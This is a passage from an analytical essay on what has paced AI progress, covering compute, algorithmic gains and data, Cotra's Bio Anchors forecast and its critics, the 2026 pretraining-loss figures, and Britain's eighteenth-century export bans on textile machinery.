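In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give the best evidence that methods depend on compute. They started from an earlier estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, they removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. All of them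 together, including the change to the transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9.

The team then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew as the models improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues put the gap at about 77-fold for 2017 compute levels and, by extrapolation, at 352-fold for 2023 levels. Another important change, in how developers divide their compute between a larger model and more text, cut the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7 at the 2023 level. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gains the team could account for.

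Much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may therefore be the growing benefits of two old ones, which developers obtained by buying more chips. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such an idea can look unimpressive in a small experiment. For example, an influential 2020 version of the rule for dividing compute allotted too little to text, partly because it was based on experiments with models that were too small. A better version followed in 2022.

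The size of these effects is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and drew conclusions about models up to a million times larger. The team also says that better settings might have helped the LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale up. But even if the effects are modest, a shortage of chips also slows the improvement of methods.

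Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize), was more sceptical of compute's role. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett 2025), he listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the experiments that introduced each one. About half would have been possible if researchers had had only eight H100 chips, and about the same share if they had been limited to the amount of compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

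The transformer was one of the inventions that needed little compute. Its inventors at Google used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all the experiments in their 2017 paper, on a single machine with eight chips. GPT-4's training took about 500,000 times as much. The hardware of 2012 would have been enough. Twenty of the gaming cards used for AlexNet could have done the same arithmetic in six weeks at 35% utilisation, although their small memories would have made the work harder. A lack of compute therefore did not prevent the transformer's invention between 2012 and 2017. The missing prerequisites were more likely other ideas, since several parts of the design, including its central "attention" mechanism, date only from 2014 to 2016. If we count those parts as prerequisites, the transformer came about a year after the last of them.

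Peter Barnett counts only published successes, so his figures leave out failed experiments, the earlier research that each innovation built on and most of the later work that confirmed it at larger scale. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so they might have needed less than he estimates. New ideas are also getting more expensive. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. If the trend continues, a typical innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute.

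The two studies are compatible. A small team could invent the transformer on one machine and see that it outperformed other architectures, but only much larger runs could show how much its lead would grow. A shortage of chips would therefore probably have delayed the large investments in transformers more than the invention itself.

### Was everyone waiting for data?

A model also needs data to learn from. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested that a lack of data had been the main obstacle. He took six famous AI successes and counted how many years before each one the main algorithm had first been published and the main dataset had become available.

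| Success | Year | Years since algorithm | Years since dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition at human level | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue's win over Kasparov | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM Watson's win at *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet's image recognition | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player | 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | | 18 | 2.7 |

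The reasoning is sound in principle, but Wissner-Gross dates each algorithm from its earliest ancestor and often dates the data from the latest version. GoogLeNet used a new variant of a 25-year-old design. Watson's data included a one-year-old copy of Wikipedia, but Wikipedia itself had existed since 2001. Counting from 2001 raises the average for datasets from 2.7 years to 4.2. That is still far below the average of 18 years for algorithms, but six well-known successes chosen by Wissner-Gross himself can't establish a general rule.

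Hippke's experiments count against the theory for chess. Wissner-Gross says the important dataset for Deep Blue was a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games, which helped it choose its opening moves. Hippke found that such opening books have only a small influence on modern programs, and ran the 2021 tests without them. Better ways of searching and judging positions would have helped a 1990s program much more than another collection of games. The table also has no column for hardware, which was new in several of these cases.

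Wissner-Gross thought that, given the right data, the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might already be enough for machines to pass standardised exams within a few years. Language models passed such exams within about seven years, but they used a design from 2017. GPT-4, which did well on many of them, was also too large for NVIDIA's chip stock of 2016. His date was roughly right, but progress probably required better algorithms and more hardware as well as data.

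Recent evidence suggests that data plays a larger role in efficiency. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with each combination of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At the largest size they tried, 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. They warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from both poor and good text. The recipes may also help large models more, by preventing training from breaking down.

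Most of the text collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same huge copy of the web. The gain came largely from learning which pages to keep, which is as much an improvement in method as in data. For GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded GPT-4, Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* puts the cost of producing the unprocessed training text at about $660,000. The total compute for a typical model of this kind cost about 31 times as much, so a company that could pay for the chips could easily pay for the text. This applies to models that learn mainly from the web. Other kinds of AI may be short of data; for example, no comparable store of recorded movements existed for robots.

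### Chips built for video games

The hardware for neural networks arrived partly by accident. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available machines, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost out in this way for decades. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way to adjust a network by working backwards from its errors, in the 1960s and reinvented it twice. By 1989 they had combined it with the kind of network that later transformed image recognition. But a large network needs huge numbers of simple calculations at once, and ordinary processors work through instructions largely in sequence.

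Several groups built special machines for AI in the 1980s and 1990s, many of them suited to the rule-based programs that most researchers then preferred. The machines made for neural networks had too few buyers to pay for new versions. Meanwhile, chipmakers developed graphics processors for video games, which, like neural networks, need many simple calculations at once. In the 2000s researchers began to train networks on these chips. Hooker illustrates the difference with two systems that learned to recognise cats. Google's used 16,000 processor cores in 2012. A year later, another group did the same task with two ordinary processors and four graphics chips.

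Google's version shows that the task was possible without graphics chips, at a much higher price. The games industry therefore affected when neural networks became affordable more than when they became physically possible. Without millions of players buying graphics cards, somebody else would have had to pay for the chips. According to Hooker, a new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Many governments could have afforded that in the 1990s if they had believed in neural networks. On this account, the missing prerequisite was confidence in the idea, which people lacked because they couldn't try it at a useful size.

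Hooker's account probably exaggerates how complete the methods were. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and added modern techniques, which cut its errors by 60%, according to *深度神经网络*, a summary of the work. So researchers in 1989 lacked useful ideas as well as suitable chips. Hooker also concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

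The same accident can speed up some kinds of AI and delay others. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) notes that graphics chips drew researchers to the methods that ran well on them. It adds that today's chips are designed for transformers, which may hold back alternatives such as models that produce a whole text at once and then refine it. If one of those alternatives would have been better, AI is arriving later than it could have. If not, the gaming market made it arrive sooner. Either way, the timing depended on what people bought to play video games.

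### Three decisions that may have sped AI up

Drago argues that a few people's choices brought artificial general intelligence decades closer. Google published the transformer when it would have earned more by keeping it secret. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and donors who expected no return promised it a billion dollars. It later released ChatGPT, although most people inside the company doubted it would succeed. As evidence, Drago cites how much experts have shortened their forecasts since 2020. But they might have done so because they had underestimated the technology, even if none of these choices had sped up its development.

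Gundlach's results allow a rough upper estimate of how long AI would have been delayed if nobody had invented the transformer. At the compute levels of 2017, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much compute to match a transformer. The compute used for notable AI models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and at that pace a 77-fold increase takes about three years. Closing the 352-fold gap of 2023 would take a little over four. The delay could have been longer if developers had lost interest in language models that improved so slowly. But it would have been shorter if another team had found something like the transformer within a year or two, which seems likely given how little it cost to invent.

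ChatGPT came too late to affect the GPT-4 example. OpenAI released it in November 2022, three months after it finished training GPT-4. The release started a rush of investment, so it may have brought later models forward. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, and somebody would surely have released such a system to the public before long, though there is no good way to say when.

The best evidence on OpenAI's willingness to spend comes from GPT-3. The Rethink Priorities study *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier 2022) estimates that GPT-3 appeared 11 months earlier than people following the field would have expected, with a 90% confidence interval of 5 to 17 months. Cottier thinks the most likely reason is that OpenAI was willing to pay for more compute than its rivals, especially Google.

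The 11 months is an average of three estimates. The general trend in training compute put a model of GPT-3's size 25 months later than it came, but that trend describes average models. Allowing for the fact that the largest models usually lie well above the trend reduced the gap to two months. A researcher's passing remark suggested about a year. Cottier gave these weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

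If the second estimate is right, OpenAI's spending hardly mattered, but all three estimates are far shorter than the decades Drago has in mind. Several such decisions in a row could add up to a difference of a few years, but only if each one made the next possible.

### How long did rivals take to catch up?

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Rethink Priorities found that DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers for such a model, but had not known that a very large language model would be so useful. For everyone else, the main obstacles were compute and then expertise. Meta, the first company to succeed in deliberately copying GPT-3, took about two years.

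Publication dates can make a rival look slower than it was. DeepMind had finished Gopher by December 2020 but didn't announce it until a year later. Judging by publication dates alone, Gopher came 19 months after GPT-3 instead of seven.

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of the models that followed GPT-4. The table shows the number of months from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to each rival's announcement.

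| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Announced | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | March 2023 | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | December 2023 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | March 2024 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | July 2024 | 16 |

Google therefore took nine months to pass GPT-4's training compute, and reported that Gemini Ultra also beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Anthropic matched GPT-4's performance after a year. The compute figure for Claude 3 Opus is weaker evidence, because Epoch AI inferred it from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The gaps grow by seven months if we count from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4. But we would then also need the dates when its rivals finished training their models, which are mostly unknown.

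These times support the reply to Drago in part. If OpenAI alone had decided not to build GPT-4, a similar model would probably have appeared within a year or two. But OpenAI's rivals knew that a model of this kind worked and that customers wanted it, so they were not independent inventors. Knowing this matters a lot to a company deciding whether to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. Cottier estimates that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with a range of 1 to 18. Adding that to Gopher's seven-month lag gives about 13 months for DeepMind without OpenAI's example, with a range of 8 to 25.

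Followers also get cheaper tools. The final training run for Meta's copy of GPT-3 cost about $1.7 million, against about $12 million for the original, and the core team was 11 people instead of 25. Part of the saving came from newer chips, and Meta could also use NVIDIA's free software for training very large models, two advantages that an inventor working alone in 2020 did not have.

The gaps have since become shorter. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched o1-preview 4.3 months later with its R1 model, according to *How far behind are open models?*. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* reports that open models have taken half as long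 to catch up in each new generation as in the one before.

SemiAnalysis attributes this to imitation. Rivals work out what the leader did, and some train their own models on the leader's answers, a technique called distillation. Both help rivals catch up faster but don't speed up invention. If OpenAI had never released o1-preview, DeepSeek would have lacked proof that the approach worked, and we can't tell from the 4.3 months how much longer it would then have needed.

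## Can the argument forecast when advanced AI arrives?

To forecast advanced AI from the history of invention, a forecaster has to identify the binding constraint, estimate the level advanced AI requires, extend the current trend to that level, and add a short lag. For past inventions, we know both the constraint and the level from hindsight. The calculation of when GPT-4 became feasible started from 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure available only because OpenAI had already trained the model. In 2018 nobody knew how much compute it would take to do well on standardised exams. Kokotajlo's guess about the aeroplane also had the benefit of hindsight.

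People who had to guess did much worse, even when they knew the subject well. Two examples appear in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 1901 a dejected Wilbur Wright predicted that powered flight was a thousand years away, but he flew two years later. The physicist Leo Szilard was the first to predict nuclear chain reactions, and in 1939 he could warn the American government about atomic weapons, but he had no way of knowing that the first test was six years off.

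### Counting operations in the brain

Forecasts of advanced AI usually base the required computing power on the human brain, the only known object that can already do what such an AI would do. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, because programmers knew roughly how to imitate its detection of edges and movement. He estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions a second to match it. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He extended the trend in computer prices and expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

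The hardware arrived roughly on time. With NVIDIA's A100 chips, 10¹⁴ operations a second cost around $4,800 in 2020, and the price has fallen since. The comparison is approximate, because one of the chip's operations does less than one of his instructions. But a chip this fast does nothing like what a brain does until somebody has trained a model to run on it, and training a model takes far more computation than running it.

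In 2021 Kokotajlo proposed a milestone that includes training. Once developers can train a network as large as the human brain for as long as a human lifetime, he argued, human-level AI should be possible in principle, and working out the details shouldn't take more than a few years. He deliberately left "size" and "training time" vague, and the date depends heavily on how we define them. If a lifetime is thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds, Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second for the brain gives a total of 10²³ FLOP, which is roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁷ operations a second, the total is 10²⁶ FLOP, which xAI exceeded with Grok-3 in 2025. If size means the number of adjustable connections, however, Kokotajlo estimated that the largest network of 2021 was only a thousandth as big as the brain. On the earliest of these readings,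 developers reached the milestone in 2020 and the few years he allowed for the details have passed, but AI does not yet do most of the work that people do.

Ajeya Cotra produced the most elaborate forecast of this kind in 2020, while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her report, known as Biological Anchors, weights several guesses about how much computation is required. Some are based on how much training a network that computes as much as a brain would need to learn tasks that take seconds, weeks or years. The largest is the total computation done by the nervous systems of all animals over the whole of evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms. Cotra then projected how much developers would spend, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how quickly better methods would reduce the computation needed. Her median date for when enough computation would be available was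 2053.

### Right about spending, wrong about methods

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander found that most of this forecast had held up. Developers' spending and the price of computation had moved about as Cotra expected, and AI had improved largely because of bigger training runs. She made a small error by leaving out the growing length of those runs, and a large one by putting algorithmic progress at about 30% a year when it was nearer 200%. The compute needed for a given result halves every 2.6 years at 30%, but every seven and a half months at 200%.

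Cotra's main evidence was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2019. The newest needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's level of performance. The compute required had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency rose 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for advanced AI because researchers can't test their improvements directly on a system that nobody has built, and because such a system might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

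Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the choice of task. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between an easy task and a hard one, and matching AlexNet was easy. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that the size of the training run also matters, because many new methods save more compute in larger runs. Cotra had warned readers about this part of the report, writing, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

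A simplified example shows how much one growth rate can do. Suppose advanced AI needs 10¹⁰ times as much compute as today's largest training run, a gap of ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). More compute and better methods both help to close the gap, and their gains multiply:

years to close the gap = orders of magnitude ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in compute × yearly gain from methods)

If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve 1.3-fold, the combined growth is 5.2-fold a year, and the gap of ten orders of magnitude closes in about 14 years (10 ÷ log₁₀ 5.2). If methods improve threefold a year instead, the combined growth is 12-fold, and the gap closes in about 9 years (10 ÷ log₁₀ 12).

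| Gap to close | Methods improve 1.3× a year | Methods improve 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 orders of magnitude | 11 years | 7 years |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 14 years | 9 years |
| 12 orders of magnitude | 17 years | 11 years |

An error of a factor of 100 in the required level moves the date by two or three years, while the error in methods moves it by four to six. Fast growth makes the date less sensitive to the required level, which is why Alexander can say that Cotra's stranger guesses hardly mattered. He says that dropping all of them except the brain with a horizon of hours to days would barely change her estimate, because the highest and lowest guesses cancel out, though he admits that this may have been luck. If the plausible requirements run from 10²⁴ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP, the dates stay far apart at every growth rate in the table.

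The distance in Cotra's model was about 12 orders of magnitude, so the bottom row, counted from 2020, gives 2037 or 2031. In 2025 John Crox did the recalculation properly, using Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of Cotra's model, which adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. The revision gave 2043, but with growth rates measured by Epoch AI it gave 2030. Alexander remarks that this date fits current opinion, and he regards the episode as encouraging for forecasters. It is encouraging about the model's structure, but agreement with current opinion in the field doesn't test the date, since many people in the field have watched the same trends.

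The original forecast was also too confident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now typical. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out that this was likely because Cotra used single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress, instead of ranges that would have carried her uncertainty through to the answer. Someone who thought values of 1.3 and 3 equally likely would have reported two dates several years apart.

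In judging whether policy can move the date, the most important fact about these growth rates is their cause. Compute grows fourfold a year mainly because companies decide to spend more, as the chip price data showed. Extending the trend assumes that companies will keep increasing their spending and that governments will keep letting them.

### Is compute the right thing to count?

Yudkowsky objected to the whole method when Cotra's report appeared. He didn't believe that the amount of computation used by a brain or by evolution is much help in estimating how much an AI developer needs, because developers are not copying either process. He also expected that some new approach would make the calculation irrelevant, and that it would be too different from existing methods to be treated as a yearly percentage improvement in algorithms.

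The first half of this objection is strong. A rough estimate is usually still useful when its parts are wrong, because the errors partly cancel. If five factors are each wrong by about a factor of two, in random directions, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. But this only works when each factor measures something relevant. If the amount of computation in nematodes has no bearing on how much an AI needs, giving it a small weight doesn't make the average more accurate. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to computation in the brain.

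Kokotajlo answers that the brain's complexity is weak evidence of how hard AI is to build. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and wouldn't fit through the birth canal, so evolution would have favoured intricate designs even if a simple one worked at that size. Developers are free to build the simple one. This is a good reply to people who think AI must be far off because the brain is mysterious, but it doesn't establish how large the simple design has to be, which a forecaster needs to know.

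Alexander thinks events have so far favoured Cotra on the second half of Yudkowsky's objection. He sees only two breaks in the record: one around 2010, when training runs began to grow much faster, and one around 2024, when reasoning models such as o1-preview appeared. Cotra had already allowed for the first, and Alexander considers the second too small to count as the upheaval Yudkowsky seemed to expect. That judgement depends partly on definition, because reasoning models gained a great deal of ability without a matching increase in the compute for basic training. Alexander grants that the change came in a quantity Cotra wasn't measuring. A forecaster who tracked only training compute would not have predicted it.

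Yudkowsky also gave a reason to expect AI before the 2050s that didn't need any calculation. If existing methods would work only in the 2050s, many capable people would spend the decades before then looking for better ones, and would probably find some. So either deep learning would succeed early or something else would replace it. His conclusion that Cotra's date was too late now looks right, but his reasoning gives only an upper limit on the wait, not a date. It resembles the short-lag claim.

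The forecaster Carl Shulman has made a simpler argument that doesn't rely on the brain. He reasons that developers are multiplying the resources that go into AI several times faster than they did for most of the field's history, so they pass through more of the possible requirements each year, and this year's increase is unusually likely to be enough. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on the theory of AI alignment, accepts this reasoning only if developers are scaling up *every* input that AI needs. He thinks that deep new ideas about intelligence are one of those inputs, and that they come from a few original thinkers, often one after another. In his view, thousands of new researchers speed this up only a little, because most of them vary and enlarge existing systems.

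He applies the same point to the idea that, with enough compute, developers could rerun evolution. Somebody would have to design the simulation, and he expects most designs to produce nothing of interest. If so, Cotra's most extreme guess isn't a safe upper limit either.

Benson-Tilsen is right that a trend in compute can date advanced AI only if compute is the last prerequisite to arrive. The history of the transformer gives his objection some support, since the hardware needed to invent it existed years before anyone invented it. Progress since 2020 counts somewhat against the objection, because developers have kept finding the ideas they needed as they scaled up, including reasoning models, though this doesn't prove they will find the next one as quickly. Nobody can measure ideas or count how many are missing, so the objection widens the range of dates without giving forecasters a new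 central estimate.

Kokotajlo considers whether the missing idea is a way to learn from as little data as people do. Neural networks need far more, and there is little data on jobs such as running a company. Larger networks learn more from each example, but someone could argue from the trend that they would still be less efficient than people after growing by a few more orders of magnitude, and that decades of research have failed to close the gap. He calls this a good argument but doesn't accept it, because he suspects that an equally plausible case against aeroplanes existed in 1895, based on the difficulty of controlling them. The comparison supports him less than he suggests, because control held others up for years and may have been the last problem the Wrights solved.

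#### Trends against hunches

The evidence is mixed for a common reply to all these objections, that even a crude forecast from trends beats intuition. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected in 2021 that the first truly general AI would arrive in 2049, then moved the date to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. Cotra's forecast of 2053 was no better than the crowd's first date, and her revised forecast in 2022, which was 2040, was close to its second. The crowd wasn't relying purely on intuition either, because many of its members had probably read her report.

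Other forecasts without an explicit model did badly too. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

When a model like Cotra's is wrong, somebody can find the error. Crox could replace one rate with a measured one and see how the result changed. When the Metaculus forecast moved by 16 years in two years, nobody could point to the assumption that had failed. Being able to find the error is very useful to anyone who has to keep revising a plan, even if the model's first date was just as wrong.

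### Pretraining loss in 2026

Cotra's model predicts the compute available for training and assumes that ability follows. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), which OpenAI published in November 2026, allows a closer look at that assumption because it gives the company's record of *pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, so lower is better. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards progress in this kind of prediction as the key to understanding the advance of AI.

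OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code held out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct continuation rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

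Cotra, who now works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, helped to analyse the figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined lines to the results for 13 models released since 2022. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the step from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years instead of just under one. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gives a range of four to ten.

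OpenAI's loss barely moved for almost three years before February 2026, while the world's chip stock multiplied. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4. In February 2026 the loss began improving seven times as fast, but the chip stock's growth did not speed up to match. A forecaster who knew only the hardware would have expected steady improvement throughout and would have been wrong in both periods.

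In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the break. gw argues that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and caught up with the computing power it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the first of the new models as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, the steep line shows how fast OpenAI used up its hardware overhang.

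If that is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either line. The loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the 0.76 model in 2026, or nearly 0.06 a year. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the recent rate, about 15 months at the average rate, and more than three years at the old one.

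OpenAI thinks that many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that AI would contribute to those discoveries. If so, progress could be faster than even the recent rate, and the supply of new ideas, which Benson-Tilsen considers nearly fixed, would start to grow with the supply of chips.

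Some of the break may also come from the measurement. The sample of code is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can shift the score. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts it. Anthropic's record, published in December 2026, also appears to show a faster fall in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies use different text, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

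#### From loss to ability

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not be enough to predict how capable the finished model will be. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers the loss a good predictor of a model's strength at the end of pretraining.

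The two kinds of measure diverged again in 2026, this time in the other direction. OpenAI's loss plunged, but METR found no matching break in two indexes that combine many tests of capability, its own and Epoch AI's. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest, only as a possibility, that models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that OpenAI's models have varied in how much of their capability comes from each skill. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much the loss misses for open-weight models. It found that among reasoning models with the same loss, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

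So a forecast from hardware alone has to convert chips to loss and then loss to ability. Both conversions are uncertain, and neither rate has stayed constant for even four years. Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The level of loss required for advanced AI is just as unknown as the required level of computation was when forecasters counted operations in the brain. Nobody knows how far the loss can fall either, a problem that Pachocki himself raises, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). No model can reach zero loss, because some text is unpredictable.

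### One threshold or several?

A forecaster can avoid both conversions by extending a trend in ability itself. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for models released from 2024 on, so horizons grow about tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold.

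This trend has broken at least once, and people disagree about why. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none. The blogger nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. On this reading, each company gained once from the same new method, and anyone who mistook Anthropic's speed-up for a new acceleration of the whole field would forecast dates that are too early.

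Forecasting a date from the trend still requires choosing an end point. Lengthening the horizon from one working day to one working month (about 170 hours) takes 4.4 doublings, which is 31 months at the old rate or 15 at the new one. Reaching a working year takes eight doublings, which is 56 months at the old rate or 28 at the new one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would begin to improve itself seriously at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months. Alexander doubts that general AI requires a horizon of years, since most projects take less than a year or can be divided into parts that do.

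These end points are stand-ins for "advanced AI", and forecasters mean different things by it. METR's *Notes* list a February 2026 model by Thomas Kwa in which AI does 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. Kokotajlo pointed out in 2021 that AI could transform the world without matching people's general abilities, for instance with very powerful tools for research or persuasion. AI that meets that standard may need much less computation than a brain. Barnett and colleagues set a much higher threshold, AI that can do virtually every human job.

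Each threshold has its own prerequisites, and the last to arrive may differ. Proving theorems and writing code require little besides computers, and a machine can check many of the results, which suits reinforcement learning. Cleaning also requires robots, a thousand of them for a thousand rooms. No forecast based on training compute includes the price of a robot hand or the time needed to record people scrubbing floors. A forecaster could correctly predict that AI research will be automated in 2032 and still have no date for automated cleaning. Automated researchers would probably design better robots sooner than people would, but how much sooner depends partly on how long factories take to build them.

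## Have governments changed when a technology arrived?

Past attempts to stop or speed up a technology give some idea of how much governments can change when it arrives. The best measure is how many years a policy delayed or advanced the technology, judged where possible by comparison with another country, region or industry that the policy didn't cover.

A policy can delay the first working example of a technology, delay most people's use of it after working examples exist, or prevent the technology from ever arriving. The difference matters because the fixed-date claim is mostly about invention, while most of the bans that people cite in this debate restricted use.

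### Britain's ban on exporting machinery

Between 1695 and 1786 Parliament passed laws to keep textile machinery, and the workers who understood it, inside the country. Skilled workers could not legally emigrate until the mid-1820s, and export controls on machinery lasted until 1843. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, traced the policy through government records and concluded that it became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

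British spinning machines reached other countries early. In the mid-1760s, James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny, which let one worker spin many threads at once, and a French official had brought it to France by 1771. Richard Arkwright patented a water-powered spinning frame in 1769, and mechanics in France were building machines of that type by 1785. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice who had memorised the machinery, helped found a mill in Rhode Island in 1793. William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter, began building spinning machines in Belgium in 1799, according to *A History of Western Society*.

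Given these dates, the ban can have delayed the first jenny in France by at most about six years, and the first Arkwright frame by at most 16 years in France and 24 in the United States. The actual delays were probably much shorter, since a new machine takes time to spread even when nobody obstructs it. The ban may also have helped Britain's competitors. *Unstable Diffusion* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that American firms sold textile machines to foreign customers who could not easily buy British ones.

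Widespread use took much longer, at least in France. Juhász's *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2014) reports that French machine-spun yarn still cost twice as much as British yarn in 1803, and partly blames the ban. The French could get blueprints and some British engineers, but they had little access to the practical skill that comes with imported machines and experienced workers. Pseudoerasmus's *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* (2016) doubts that the ban mattered much, because people evaded it and because New England, which faced the same ban, was arguably more advanced than France. Allen's *The Industrial Revolution in miniature* argues that the jenny was unprofitable in France because wages were low compared with the price of machines.

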